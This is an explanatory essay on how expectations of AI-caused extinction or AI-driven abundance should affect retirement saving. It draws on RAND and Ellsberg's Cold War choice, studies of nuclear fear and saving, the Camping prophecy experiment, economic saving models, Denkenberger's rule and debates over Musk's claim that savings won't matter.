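Soares's decision has a well-known Cold War precedent. Mowshowitz writes that the employees of RAND, a think tank with close ties to the Pentagon, "famously did not contribute to their retirement accounts" because they expected to die before they needed the money. He gives no source, and the evidence is weaker than "famously" suggests.

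### One analyst at RAND

Before he leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, in 1971, Daniel Ellsberg worked on nuclear strategy at RAND, a period he describes in his book *The Doomsday Machine*. He and his colleagues thought they were "working to save the world," but he had so little hope of success that he didn't pay into RAND's "extremely generous" retirement plan, according to Bunk's *Daniel Ellsberg Is Still Thinking About the Papers He Didn’t Get to Leak*.

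That profile attributes the choice to Ellsberg alone. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Daniel Ellsberg Was a Hero Long Before the Pentagon Papers* reports that he and most of his colleagues at RAND expected some armed conflict between the superpowers in the coming decade. That shared expectation may explain why a story about Ellsberg came to be told about the whole staff, but colleagues who agreed with his forecast could still have taken the pension. Mowshowitz also overstates RAND's role when he puts it in charge of nuclear planning. RAND gave advice, and a staff at the Strategic Air Command drew up the war plan.

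Ellsberg's case resembles Soares's quite closely. Both men worked full time to prevent the disaster they expected, and both cited their expectations when they explained why they weren't saving. But Ellsberg's fear rested partly on a mistake. When he joined RAND in 1959, he believed the Soviet Union was ahead of the United States in missiles, and that deterring a surprise attack was therefore the country's overriding problem. In *Extended Biography*, Ellsberg calls this "missile gap" a delusion that all his colleagues shared, and says he didn't discover the error until late 1961.

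Ellsberg had been wrong about his original reason for expecting a war, but he then found others that he considered better. As he learned how the military controlled its nuclear weapons, he came to think that officers in Asia might feel entitled to launch an attack without the president's order, and that they could easily get around the safeguards. There was no nuclear war, and Ellsberg died in 2023 at 92, about 27 years after he turned 65.

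Mowshowitz thinks not saving was perhaps "not so crazy" given the close calls of the Cold War, but he still doesn't recommend it. He thinks a small but real risk of nuclear war should not have radically changed how most people lived, unless they could do something about it.

### Nuclear fear and national saving

The economist Joel Slemrod studied whether the same fear affected whole countries. In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986), he argued that a greater threat of war shortens the future people expect to have, which makes them less willing to put off spending. He took a standard equation for predicting how much Americans save and tried adding different measures of how threatened they felt. One was the Doomsday Clock, on which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* shows how close it thinks the world is to catastrophe. Americans tended to save less when the threat seemed greater.

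The main weakness is that the clock's hands moved only about a dozen times between 1947 and the mid-1980s. With so few movements, it is hard to separate the effect of fear from the effects of other changes over those decades, such as the expansion of Social Security, the rise and fall of inflation, and easier borrowing. The clock also reflects the judgment of the *Bulletin* rather than the public's. It stood at seven minutes to midnight throughout the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when many people were terrified.

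Comparing countries at about the same time avoids some of these problems. In *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, Slemrod (1990) compared nineteen countries using surveys that asked people how likely they thought a world war was. The private saving rate was about four percentage points lower where the share of people who thought a world war was likely was ten percentage points higher.

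That effect is too large to take at face value. If only the additional ten percent of people who expected war had saved less, they would each have had to cut their saving by about 40% of their income to lower the national rate by four points, and few people save that much to begin with. The survey answers may reflect a fear that people who didn't call war likely also felt, though less strongly. Or the more fearful countries may have saved less for other reasons.

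The United States illustrates the second possibility. According to an abstract for a research grant on war and saving, listed on Grantome, Americans had long had exceptionally high expectations of nuclear war and one of the lowest personal saving rates among industrialized countries, which fits the theory. But Americans also had unusually easy access to credit, and until the tax reform of 1986 they could deduct the interest on consumer loans from their taxable income. In a sample of nineteen countries, one or two like this can strongly influence the result.

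### What fearful Americans told interviewers

Slemrod then worked with the political scientist Bruce Russett on data about individuals, which is closer to the question that Soares's choice raises. Russett and Slemrod (1992), in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, start from a striking pair of Gallup polls. At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or higher. By 1989 that had fallen to 29%. (The *American Economic Review* published their study in 1993.)

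In 1983, about half the country held a forecast similar to Soares's in its odds and time horizon, though most people would expect a world war to leave some survivors.

Russett and Slemrod used telephone surveys from April and October 1990 to compare people who feared nuclear war with people who didn't. People who rated war as more likely were less likely to be adding to their savings rather than drawing them down. Fearful people also reported less favorable changes in their saving, and planned to save less relative to what they were already saving. These relationships remained after the researchers controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological differences.

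Everyone in such a comparison lives in the same country at the same time, so national changes in taxes or inflation can't easily explain the result, but other differences between people might. Someone who is gloomy about war may also be gloomy about keeping a job, or may have had a hard life that left little money to save. Russett and Slemrod's psychological controls should catch some of this, but survey questions measure temperament only roughly. Their result is statistically significant, so chance alone would rarely produce it, but the relationship can still be too small to matter much to a household.

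If fear of war reduces saving, Americans should have saved more as that fear fell between 1983 and 1989. Instead, the personal saving rate went down, and it fell further in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. This doesn't refute Russett and Slemrod, because rising share prices made many households feel rich enough to save less, and the rate might have fallen even faster if people had still been afraid. But it suggests that fear of war had a fairly minor influence on saving. Americans were still far from giving up on saving in 1983, when half of them thought the odds of a world war were at least even.

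### Expecting one's own death

People's expectations of how long they will live offer another test, since these differ for reasons unrelated to war. In *YOLO* (2019), the economists Rawley Heimer, Kristian Myrseth and Raphael Schoenle asked Americans how likely they were to survive over various periods and compared the answers with actual death rates. Young adults underestimated their chances of survival, and old people overestimated theirs.

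They then put these beliefs into a standard model of how people save and spend over a lifetime. In the model, young people with the surveyed beliefs saved 26% less than they would have with accurate ones, and retirees drew down their assets 27% more slowly. The model also matched data on actual spending much better than a version with accurate beliefs did.

The 26% comes from the model, so it shows how much such beliefs would matter to people who plan as the model assumes. Heimer and his colleagues also found in the survey responses that people with more distorted beliefs about their survival saved differently, even after allowing for attitude to risk, cognitive ability, and social and economic position. But this is still a correlation, and poor health, for instance, could make a person expect an early death and also make it harder to earn enough to save.

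For someone like Soares, the most useful finding in this work is that the effect is modest. The young people in the model underestimated their chances of living to old age, and as a result they saved about a quarter less but did not stop saving.

Expecting extinction should reduce saving more than expecting an ordinary early death, because a parent who expects to die young may save more to leave money to the children. The Grantome abstract notes that nuclear war threatens both of the usual purposes of saving, retirement and bequests, and the same is true of an AI that kills everyone. Many people who expect to live through a disaster save more, because they want money or supplies for afterward. Some of the Americans who told Gallup that war was likely must have hoped to survive it, and this would have weakened the relationship between their fear and their saving.

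### Five dollars before Judgment Day

None of these studies could assign people a belief about the future or measure exactly how strongly they held it. Harold Camping's prophecy gave four economists an unusual chance to measure the strength of a belief. Camping, whose radio network was called Family Radio, predicted that God would take the faithful up to heaven on May 21, 2011, and that everyone else would suffer on earth until its destruction that October.

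For *The economics of faith* (2016), Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues offered some of Harold Camping's followers a choice of payments in the weeks before his predicted date of May 21. They could have $5 at once or a larger sum, up to $500, in four weeks. By then May 21 would have passed, and if the prediction was right, they would have no use for the money.

The economists made the same offers to a group of Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect Christ to return but don't set a date. (Their church grew out of the preacher William Miller's failed prediction that Christ would return in 1844.) Like most people in such experiments, the Adventists agreed to wait if the later payment was moderately larger. Almost all of Camping's followers took the $5, even when the later payment was $500.

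The size of the rejected payment shows how sure they were. Let q be the chance, in a follower's opinion, that the later money will be of any use, and let d be the weight that person gives to a dollar in four weeks compared with a dollar today. If only the money matters, taking $5 now over X dollars later makes sense when

5 > q × d × X

For most people, d is close to 1 over a period as short as four weeks, and the Adventists' choices help confirm this. So the smallest later payment worth waiting for depends almost entirely on q.

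| Chance that the later money will be useful | Later payment worth as much as $5 now |
|---|---|
| 99% | $5.05 |
| 50% | $10 |
| 10% | $50 |
| 1% | $500 |

A follower who turned down $500 therefore acted as if the chance that life would go on as usual was less than about 1%. Most people with serious doubts would have accepted a later payment of much less than $500.

This is much better evidence of belief than a lack of savings. Other explanations for an empty 401(k), such as low pay or inertia, are not good reasons to prefer $5 now to $500 in four weeks. A very urgent need for cash might be, but it is unlikely that nearly all the followers had one and the Adventists did not. The later payment also fell just after the predicted event, so the economists could tell the belief apart from ordinary impatience. They also varied the amount, which let them estimate how strong the belief was. Not saving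 doesn't show whether someone is 30% or 99% sure of dying before retirement.

The experiment is limited because it involved only a few dozen people, and those who still followed Camping a few weeks before the date were presumably among his most committed supporters. A follower might also have seen taking the later payment as an admission of doubt, and so as a risk to salvation, which would matter far more to them than $500.

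Augenblick and colleagues include this possibility in their theory. They treat faith as something people "demand," in the economist's sense, because believing brings benefits such as the hope of heaven. This follows Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is worthwhile even if God's existence is unlikely, because the reward could be infinite. If belief works this way, some people should give it up as it becomes more expensive. Camping's followers hardly responded to the price. They may have been sincerely certain, or they may have valued their faith too highly to trade it for a few hundred dollars.

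### A date and a spread of probabilities

An observer could learn almost nothing about Soares from the same experiment, because he spreads his expectation over years instead of putting nearly all of it on a single day, as Camping's followers did. If the risk were constant, his 50% chance of extinction within a decade would mean a chance of about 0.5% in any four weeks. He should then want about $5.03 in four weeks to give up $5 today, a difference too small for an experimenter to detect.

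A longer wait would make his belief matter more, but it would also bring back the problem that the four-week experiment avoided. Someone who sees a 50% chance that they won't be alive to collect the money should want $10 in 2036 to give up $5 today, but so should someone who isn't worried about extinction and expects to earn a little over 7% a year by investing the $5.

The difference also affects what a believer should do. A follower who was certain of the May 21 date had no reason to keep money beyond it, but a person with Soares's stated forecast still has to plan for the possibility of surviving. Mowshowitz also observes that people who expected Judgment Day often made poor decisions "even given their beliefs."

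A prediction with a fixed date has the advantage that everyone soon finds out whether it was right. By May 22, 2011, Camping's prophecy had plainly failed. A forecast of 50% is much harder to refute. Suppose an observer in 1983 gave equal credit to two forecasts of world war within ten years, one of 50% and one of 5%. After ten years without a war, the observer should still have given the 50% forecast about a 34% chance of being the better one. If people are still here in 2036, Soares's forecast will be just as hard to judge, unless he has been much more confident than "more than 50%" implies.

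### Do the failures count against Soares?

The failure of every past prediction of the end of the world is a weak reason to dismiss Soares. Nobody could be alive to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so people would see an unbroken run of failures whether the danger had been large or small. Predictions of nuclear war are more informative, since a war would probably have left survivors to write about it. The absence of such a war is some evidence that the risk was lower than many Americans thought in 1983.

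Even that is little evidence about AI. Camping worked out his date from numbers in the Bible, and his mistake has no bearing on Soares's argument about what a superintelligent machine would do once it no longer needed people.

RAND is a more worrying comparison for Soares than Family Radio. Ellsberg and his colleagues were experts with access to secret intelligence, and they had thought about nuclear war more carefully than almost anyone, but they were wrong about the missile gap. Those without the highest clearances still believed in it well after 1961, as did the intelligent people around them.

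## How much less should a person save if extinction is likely?

A person who thinks they have a 50% chance of living to spend their savings should usually save somewhat more than half of what they otherwise would. This answer comes from the standard economic model of saving under an uncertain lifetime, which economists first developed for ordinary death. They still build on the version in Yaari (1965), *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*.

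### Why a risk of death works like impatience

Most people would rather have a benefit now than later, and economists measure this impatience with a discount rate. At a rate of 3%, a pleasure one year away counts for about 3% less than the same pleasure today. Yaari's model also weights each future year's spending by the chance of being alive then, so a 2% chance of dying within the year makes next year's spending count for about 2% less. *Optimal Retirement Consumption with a Stochastic Force of Mortality* (Huang, Milevsky and Salisbury, 2012) explains that the model therefore adds the death rate to the discount rate.

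Extinction can enter the model in the same way. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, give each person a yearly chance m of dying individually and a yearly chance M of dying in an extinction. The chance of surviving t years is then (1 − m)^t × (1 − M)^t. People who care only about themselves have no reason to distinguish the two risks, and their discount rate is roughly m + M.

Soares's forecast comes to about 6.7% a year if the risk is constant. This is large compared with the total discount rate in economists' models of whole economies, which Growiec and Prettner note is typically around 5% a year.

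### What insurance and children normally do

The chance of an ordinary death doesn't have to make people save for a poorer old age, because they can insure against living a long time. They do this by buying an annuity, which exchanges their savings for an income that lasts as long as they live. Suppose 100 people each put $1,000 into a pool for their old age, and half of them die before they can use it. The 50 survivors get $2,000 each, and this doubled payment offsets the 50% chance of dying before collecting.

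Barro and Friedman (1977), in *On Uncertain Lifetimes*, show that the two effects cancel if insurance is fairly priced, because a lower chance of survival reduces the value of future spending and the cost of providing for it by the same proportion. Yaari had already proved that people who don't want to leave an inheritance should put all their wealth into annuities, as *Swimming with Wealthy Sharks* (2018) recounts.

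People can't pool the risk of extinction like this. Either all 100 people are alive to collect or none are, so survivors never receive a share of anyone else's money. Life insurance doesn't help either, since extinction would leave no insurer to pay and no family to receive the payment. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) similarly assumes that investors place no value on what any asset would pay after human extinction.

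Insurers price ordinary annuities from normal death rates, so a buyer who expects extinction would get no extra income for that risk. *Annuitization and asset allocation* (2015) shows that people who disagree with an insurer about their own chance of dying may sensibly put off buying an annuity.

Children are the other usual protection. In Growiec and Prettner's model, a family that values its descendants' spending as much as its own, and whose births just replace its deaths, doesn't discount for individual deaths. Its discount rate is M alone, because extinction is the only risk that having children can't offset.

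### A model with two periods

The simplest version of the problem divides life into working years and retirement. Suppose a person has an income of 1 while working, nothing in retirement, and savings that earn no interest. They spend c1 in the first period and c2 in the second, and choose the amounts that maximize

ln(c1) + pβ ln(c2)

Here p is the chance of being alive to spend the savings, and β is patience, the weight the person would give to retirement if they were sure of reaching it. The logarithm, ln, means an extra dollar matters less to someone who already spends a lot.

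If the person saves a share s, then c1 = 1 − s and c2 = s. An extra dollar saved costs them 1/(1 − s) in satisfaction now and brings an expected pβ/s later. At the best choice these are equal, which gives

s = pβ / (1 + pβ)

With β = 1, so that retirement counts as much as the working years, the results are as follows.

| Chance of being alive to spend the money | Share of income saved | Compared with someone sure of surviving |
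|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 47% | 95% |
| 50% | 33% | 67% |
| 25% | 20% | 40% |
| 20% | 17% | 33% |
| 5% | 5% | 10% |

Saving falls more slowly than the chance of survival, because someone who saves less will be poorer in retirement, and each dollar will matter more to them. In this version, saving never reaches zero, because a retiree with no other money would have nothing to live on, and the logarithm makes their first dollar infinitely valuable. By this model, the LessWrong commenter Ustice was right that people should prepare to survive even if death is 80% likely, although they would save a third of the usual amount.

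Few people save half their income, so β = 1 is unrealistic. A lower β can represent a retirement shorter than a working life, and β = 0.176 describes someone who would normally save 15%. With a 50% chance of survival, that person should save 8.1%, just over half the usual amount. In the table, savings fall proportionally much less than the chance of survival, mainly because the people in it save so much to begin with.

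The answer also depends on how willing a person is to accept a lower standard of living later in return for a higher one now. Economists measure this willingness with the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which the logarithm assumes is 1. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, put the usual range at 0.2 to 2. If the chance of survival is 50%, someone who normally saves 15% should save about 13% at the low end of that range and about 4% at the high end. Two people who agree completely about AI could therefore be right to save quite different amounts.

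Dylan Richardson, commenting on an online post about retirement saving, argued that people have only a weak reason to make sacrifices for a distant future self, who is in some ways a different person. In the model, halving β, which represents patience, for this reason has the same effect as halving p.

The model also shows how spending should change from year to year. In an illustration by Chow and colleagues, a person discounts the future by 1% a year and can earn 2% interest, so their spending should grow by about 1% a year. If that person also expects a 6.7% annual risk of extinction, their spending should instead shrink by almost 6% a year. After ten years, if extinction hasn't happened, they will be spending about 45% less than at the start. Someone who saves less because they expect extinction lives better now and accepts being considerably poorer later if they survive.

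### When saving nothing is right

The argument against saving nothing depends on having no other money in old age, and most Americans will have some. If a person earns w while working and will receive y in retirement from other sources, the best amount to save is

s = (pβw − y) / (1 + pβ)

This is zero or negative when y is at least pβw. A negative value means the person would like to borrow against their pension. If they can't, their best option is to save nothing.

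Suppose a worker has $80,000 a year after tax and expects the average Social Security benefit of about $26,000 a year. For simplicity, assume that β is 1, retirement lasts as long as the working years, and savings earn nothing after inflation. If the worker is sure of surviving, they should save $27,000 a year. At a 50% chance of survival, they should save about $9,300. At 25%, the formula gives minus $4,800, so they should save nothing. They should save only if their chance of survival is above 32.5%.

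Investment returns make saving worthwhile at lower chances of survival. If savings double in value after inflation, which takes about twenty years at 3.5%, the same worker should save about $5,600 a year at a 25% chance of survival, and should stop saving only if that chance is below about 16%. If an old retirement account will provide another $20,000 a year, that threshold rises to about 29%.

Saving nothing can be reasonable even without a fear of extinction. Leung (2000), in *Why Do Some Households Save So Little?*, sought to explain why at least a fifth of older Americans have little or no money in the bank or in investments. He proved that people who have no heirs to provide for, can't buy annuities or borrow, and will have some income for life should use up all their savings before the oldest age they could reach, then live on that income alone. In some of his simulations, the savings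 run out just a few years after retirement. Leung also describes an opposite effect, in which people keep some money back because they may live longer than expected, and this reason applies to anyone who expects extinction but might live to 95.

A person may also have a better use for the money now. For the worker with $26,000 from Social Security, no investment returns and a 50% chance of survival, the first dollar saved is worth as much as $1.54 of ordinary spending today. A dollar spent on medical treatment or donated to a cause they care about could easily be worth more. But in the model, a worker with no other retirement income would still save something, however good the cause.

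Soares would presumably say that preventing extinction is such a use. Growiec and Prettner argue that the threat weakens the incentive to prevent it, because people who expect extinction care less about the future that prevention would protect. If the annual risk, M, is constant, humanity can expect to last about 1/M more years. Cutting the risk from 2% to 1% raises that from 50 years to 100, but cutting it from 6.7% to 5.7% raises it only from about 15 years to 17.5. This applies to small reductions in risk, however. Soares wants governments to end the danger by halting the work that causes it, and ending a danger is worth more the larger it is.

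Saving nothing also makes sense when p is close to zero. At a 1% chance of survival, someone who normally saves 15% of $80,000 should save about $140 a year, which is hardly worth opening an account for. Harold Camping's followers were at least this sure that the world would end. A forecast of "more than 50%" within a decade could also imply a chance this low of surviving to retirement, but only if the forecaster is much more pessimistic than that figure implies.

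### From a ten-year forecast to a retirement date

Soares and Hubinger gave probabilities for the next ten years, but people in their thirties or forties need to know their chance of being alive in twenty or thirty years. That chance also depends on the risk after the first ten years, which the forecasts don't cover.

If the annual extinction risk stays at 6.7%, the chance of survival halves every decade, falling to 25% after twenty years. If all the risk falls in the first decade, the chance stays at 50% from then on.

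A third possibility is that the risk is constant but unknown. The Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?* includes a simple way to handle this, which is to start by treating every level of risk from 0% to 100% per century as equally likely. Applied to decades, this gives a 50% chance of extinction in the first decade. Surviving that decade is evidence that the risk is lower, so the chance of extinction in the second falls to one third. The chance of surviving both decades is also one third.

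The table applies these figures to someone who would normally save 15% and will retire in twenty years. It uses the logarithm and assumes no other retirement income.

| Ten-year extinction forecast | What happens to the risk | Chance of surviving 20 years | Share of income to save |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Constant at 6.7% a year | 25% | 4.2% |
| 50% | Constant but unknown | 33% | 5.6% |
| 50% | All in the first decade | 50% | 8.1% |
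| 10% | Constant at 1.05% a year | 81% | 12.5% |
| 10% | All in the first decade | 90% | 13.7% |

For someone who forecasts a 50% chance of extinction, the right amount to save can almost double depending on when they expect the risk. A person who expects all of that risk in the first decade should save as much as a person who forecasts only a 29% chance but expects the risk to continue at the same rate. Someone who forecasts a 10% chance should save nearly as much as anyone else, and the timing hardly matters.

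The difference grows when the length of retirement is included. Suppose retirement begins in twenty years and would normally last another twenty. With a constant 6.7% annual risk of extinction, the chance of being alive in an average year of that retirement is only about 14%, because humanity could also die out after the person stops work. If all the risk falls in the first decade, the chance is still 50%. Both figures exclude ordinary deaths.

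The pattern that fits Soares's forecast depends on why humanity would survive the first ten years. If governments permanently halt work on superintelligence, or if he is wrong about the danger, the risk afterward should be low. If superintelligence takes longer to build than he expects, most of the danger is still to come, and the second decade could be worse than the first. He told Thompson that a halt is possible, so he should give the low-risk cases some weight.

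If the risk of extinction stayed constant, humanity would have about a 20% chance of surviving until 2049, when Soares will probably be able to make withdrawals without a penalty. That is below the 29% break-even for the imaginary worker with Social Security, an old retirement account and savings that double, so that worker should save nothing. If all the risk fell in the first decade, the chance would be 50%, and the same worker should save about $11,300 a year. Whether someone with Soares's stated forecast is right to save nothing can therefore depend on what they believe about the 2040s. Soares has not described his own view of that decade in these interviews.

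A person's confidence in the estimate matters much less. Huang and colleagues compared two retirees who agree on their chances of living to each age. One thinks those chances are fixed, and the other expects them to change unpredictably as new information arrives. With logarithmic utility, both should start by spending the same amount, and with other preferences their initial spending differs fairly little. Someone who expects to learn a lot about AI in the next few years can therefore use today's best estimate and change the plan later.

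### Denkenberger's rule

In March 2025, David Denkenberger, a researcher on global catastrophes, published *How much money should we be saving for retirement?* on the Effective Altruism Forum. He advised people to estimate the chance that transformative AI will *not* have arrived by the time they plan to retire. If that chance is X%, they should save X% of what they would normally save. He had begun a more complicated model but thought people were more likely to use a simple rule.

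For a person who normally saves 15%, the rule gives a result close to the two-period model's. The last column in this table is for someone with an elasticity of 0.5, who is more reluctant to accept a poor retirement.

| Chance that savings will matter | Denkenberger's rule | Two-period model | More cautious person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 11.3% | 11.7% | 13.3% |
| 50% | 7.5% | 8.1% | 11.1% |
| 25% | 3.8% | 4.2% | 8.1% |
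| 20% | 3.0% | 3.4% | 7.3% |

The rule's savings figure is always a little low, and for cautious people it is much too low. Denkenberger's own first calculations suggested that people should save somewhat more than this if they want to be as confident as before that they won't run out of money, but he thought most of his readers were young enough to adjust later.

His X also differs from p because it is the chance that transformative AI has not arrived, while p is the chance of being alive to spend the money. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy without killing anyone could have an X of 20% and a p close to 100%. Denkenberger uses arrival because savings might not matter if AI kills everyone or makes everyone extremely rich. Andrews and Farboodi also treat these two outcomes alike, since an extra dollar could be worthless in either. But Denkenberger accepts that AI might arrive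 and still leave people in need of savings, so his rule leaves out a case he thinks is possible.

He makes two exceptions to the rule. People who think AI will soon take their job should save more, although he suspects that learning to change direction quickly would help them even more. A generous employer match can also justify saving more. He recommends that readers who do save less give much of the difference to causes they care about, while their money can still do some good.

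Under Denkenberger's rule, Soares should have reduced his retirement saving instead of stopping it. His 2015 estimate of when AI would arrive implied, very roughly, a 26% to 60% chance that it would not have arrived by 2049. He should therefore have saved between a quarter and three-fifths of the normal amount, before counting his Google 401(k) and future Social Security.

Vasco Grilo, replying to the post, recommended a more detailed tool, a financial life model by Joel Becker that he said looked "quite comprehensive," though he had not tried it. Denkenberger answered that it takes advanced AI into account and is "way better than my heuristic!" A fuller model can handle pensions, existing savings and changes in income, which Denkenberger's rule ignores, but users still have to supply their own forecast of when the danger comes and whether it passes.

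## What is saving worth if people survive and AI does most of the work?

Even if AI soon does most of the work, whether people should save depends partly on who receives the income. To decide, they need to know their chance of survival, how much their savings will have grown by retirement, and how rich or poor they would be without those savings.

With the logarithm used for the two-period model, a dollar saved is worth this much compared with a dollar spent today:

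growth of savings × (spending now ÷ spending later)

Growth is measured after inflation, and the formula assumes the person is sure of surviving and not impatient. Someone less sure would multiply the result by their chance of survival. If the answer is above $1, saving the dollar is better than spending it now.

The table uses invented figures to apply this to a worker who spends $60,000 a year and will retire in twenty years. In the first future, AI produces enormous wealth and governments share it out. In the second, the wealth goes to the people who own the machines and the companies. In the third, AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, or a disappointing one.

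| Future | Savings multiply by | Yearly spending in retirement | Value of a dollar saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance for everyone | 5 | $600,000 | $0.50 |
| Abundance for owners | 20 | $30,000 | $40 |
| Slow change | 2 | $50,000 | $2.40 |

The owners' future matters so much that even a small chance of it can justify saving. Someone who otherwise expects abundance for everyone should still save the dollar if they give the owners' future more than about a 1.3% chance. If they also see a 50% chance that extinction comes first, the threshold rises to about a 4% chance of the owners' future, assuming humanity survives. Each extra dollar saved makes retirement less poor and the next dollar less valuable, so this isn't a reason to save everything.

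### The case that savings stop mattering

Elon Musk expects the first future. On the podcast *Moonshots with Peter Diamandis* in January 2026, he told listeners not to worry about "squirreling money away" for retirement in 10 or 20 years, because "it won't matter." *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports his predictions that AI would surpass the combined intelligence of all humans by 2030 and that humanoid robots would eventually outnumber people. He also predicted that everyone would have an income large enough to buy whatever they wanted. A month earlier, Fortune (2025) had quoted him predicting that money "disappears as a concept."

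After giving this advice, Musk said that saving will be irrelevant "if any of the things that we said are true," according to HousingWire. The word "any" makes this claim much too strong, because robots could outnumber people while a few shareholders collected everything the robots earned. Of Musk's predictions, only the universal income would replace a pension, and whether people get it depends on politics as well as technology.

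Even a generous universal income might not make saving pointless. Suppose AI makes everyone ten times richer but multiplies savings by twenty. By the formula, a saved dollar is still worth $2. It is worth less to people who get little out of extra money once they are rich. For someone with an elasticity of intertemporal substitution of 0.5, like the more cautious person compared with Denkenberger's rule, the formula divides by the square of the spending ratio, so the same dollar is worth only 20 cents. Musk's conclusion therefore holds only if the income grows faster than investments do, or if people get fairly little out of extra money once they are rich.

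Some people online make a slightly different argument for the same conclusion. They say that savings will be wasted if superintelligence kills everyone, and that if it goes well, a dollar will buy so much that a tiny income will provide a wonderful life. They therefore think people should plan only for the next twenty years or so.

The second half of this argument has a gap, because if a dollar buys more, a saved dollar does too. Savings become useless only to someone who already has enough from another source. A person with no wages, savings or public income can't afford to live even if living costs a dollar a month. The argument also relies on the claim that money stops making people happier above about $200,000 a year. Critics replied that happiness keeps rising with income, though each extra dollar adds less.

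Another objection is that savings might be most valuable just before abundance makes them unnecessary. AI might design cures for aging and most diseases while the treatments are still scarce, and people with money could be treated first.

### What financial experts told Musk's listeners

Business Insider asked seven experts on personal finance and AI about Musk's advice. All seven said people should keep paying into their 401(k)s, according to a summary in Briefly's *Do you trust AI enough to stop saving for retirement?* One objection was that AI might raise productivity and cut costs without spreading the benefits evenly. Another Briefly summary, *Elon Musk said retirement savings 'won't matter' in 20 years*, quotes one of the seven, Geoffrey Sanzenbacher of Boston College's Center for Retirement Research, who called the message "dangerous and misleading," especially with cuts to Social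 Security likely. The Pension Research Council's *Why Optimism Isn't a Retirement Strategy* (2026) reports that Wharton professor Olivia Mitchell also called the advice risky.

These warnings rest mainly on the point that saving too little could cost a person far more than saving too much. In the invented example, saving a dollar loses the equivalent of 50 cents if there turns out to be abundance for everyone, while spending it gives up $40 if only owners prosper. Musk himself runs little risk either way because, as Fox News pointed out, he has billions of dollars.

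The columnist Allison Schrager went through the possible futures one at a time in *Musk is wrong about AI and retirement* (Bloomberg, January 2026). She is optimistic about AI and thinks people need to save in all the likely futures.

If AI resembles railways or electricity, she argues, growth won't jump. It averaged just under 2% a year between 1850 and 1929, while those technologies were transforming daily life. Share prices would rise, but probably not by enough to make up for how little Americans save, and retirees would still have to pay people to look after them. If AI is more powerful and cures cancer, people will live longer and have more years of retirement to pay for. If it disappoints, shares could fall and stay low for years, and the government would collect less tax to pay for pensions.

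Schrager's point about longer lives is sound, and *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) supports it with a model. When life expectancy rises in the model, workers cut their spending by about 0.2% to save more for retirement. But because they all save more, the return on savings falls slightly. Both effects are small compared with the changes Musk has in mind.

Schrager doesn't really answer Musk, though, because she doesn't consider a future with the universal income he expects, or one in which most people lose their wages. In her most transformative future, people whose work AI can't do, such as caring for the old, earn more than before. She accepts that Musk would be right if AI killed everyone, but says this possibility shouldn't dictate anyone's retirement plans. That is reasonable only if extinction is very unlikely.

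In *If AI makes us richer, can you afford to save less?*, a Gulf News column from November 2026, Justin Varghese considers a household whose costs and pay both fall. If AI cuts a worker's monthly bills by 100 UAE dirhams, but their employer offers fewer shifts and pays 400 less, the household is 300 worse off. Cheaper construction might also do little to lower rents where many people want to live. Varghese also asks which country would pay a universal income to someone who works in the UAE and retires abroad. He advises readers to keep saving until there is a figure to put in the budget.

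### When only owners get paid

For a long time, about 60% of the economy's income has gone to workers as wages. The rest goes to the owners of capital, such as factories, buildings, machines and company shares. If AI could do every job, nearly all income might go to these owners. People who had lived on wages would then depend on what they owned, what the government gave them, or charity.

*Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) explains why earlier machines didn't have this effect. (Philip Trammell is an economist at the research group Epoch, and Dwarkesh Patel is the podcaster who hosted Kokotajlo and Erdil.) A worker with two hands gets little use from a third hammer, so as tools pile up, each new one earns its owner less, while the workers who use them become more valuable. But robots that can do everything don't need workers to operate them, so their owners could keep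 adding more and collect a growing share of all income.

Money might also buy more than it does now. An investor today has to find talented people and persuade them to take the job, and some of the best care more about their work than their pay. With AI workers, the investor could buy as many copies of the best one as the budget allowed. People without capital would lose their main way of getting ahead. They would also lose bargaining power, since a strike matters little to a government or company that doesn't need human workers.

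Trammell and Patel advise people who want a noticeable share of that future to "start accumulating capital as early as possible." They also suggest taking unusually large risks, while warning that most who do so will go bust. This advice is for people who care about their place in the wealth distribution rather than how much they can buy. Someone who just wants a comfortable old age has no reason to take those risks.

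What people own matters as well as how much. A cheap house isn't used to make chips or robots, and Trammell and Patel doubt that the very rich will want it. Homes make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and 42% of Americans owned no stocks in 2022. People with a 401(k) in a broad stock fund come closer to owning a share of the automated economy, but the fund doesn't give them direct access to private companies, whose share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

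That gap could widen. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) studies when an automated economy could fund its own expansion from the income of its machines and AI workers. Companies in such an economy would need little money from small savers and so have less reason to sell them shares.

### Maresca's race for wealth

In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), the economist Caleb Maresca modeled how people would save if they thought their wealth would determine their share of AI's earnings. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. When it arrives in his model, productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year, and AI takes over every job. The wages for those jobs then go to the households that control the AI.

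Each household's share depends on how rich it is on the day AI arrives:

share of AI labor ∝ (household's wealth ÷ average wealth)^λ

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to," and λ sets how strongly a household's share depends on its wealth. If λ is 0, every household gets the same share, as if the government had given each one an AI worker to replace its lost wages. If λ is 1, a household that is 10% richer gets 10% more. If λ is 2, it gets 21% more.

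Maresca took the chance of AI arriving in each year from the researcher Ajeya Cotra and the forecasting site Metaculus. With λ at 0, households save less than usual. For the first 5 to 12 years, they spend more than the economy produces, running down its capital, because they expect to be rich later. With λ at 1, they start by saving about 80% of what the economy produces. The interest rate on a one-year loan is then 10% to 16%, compared with about 3% when λ is 0.

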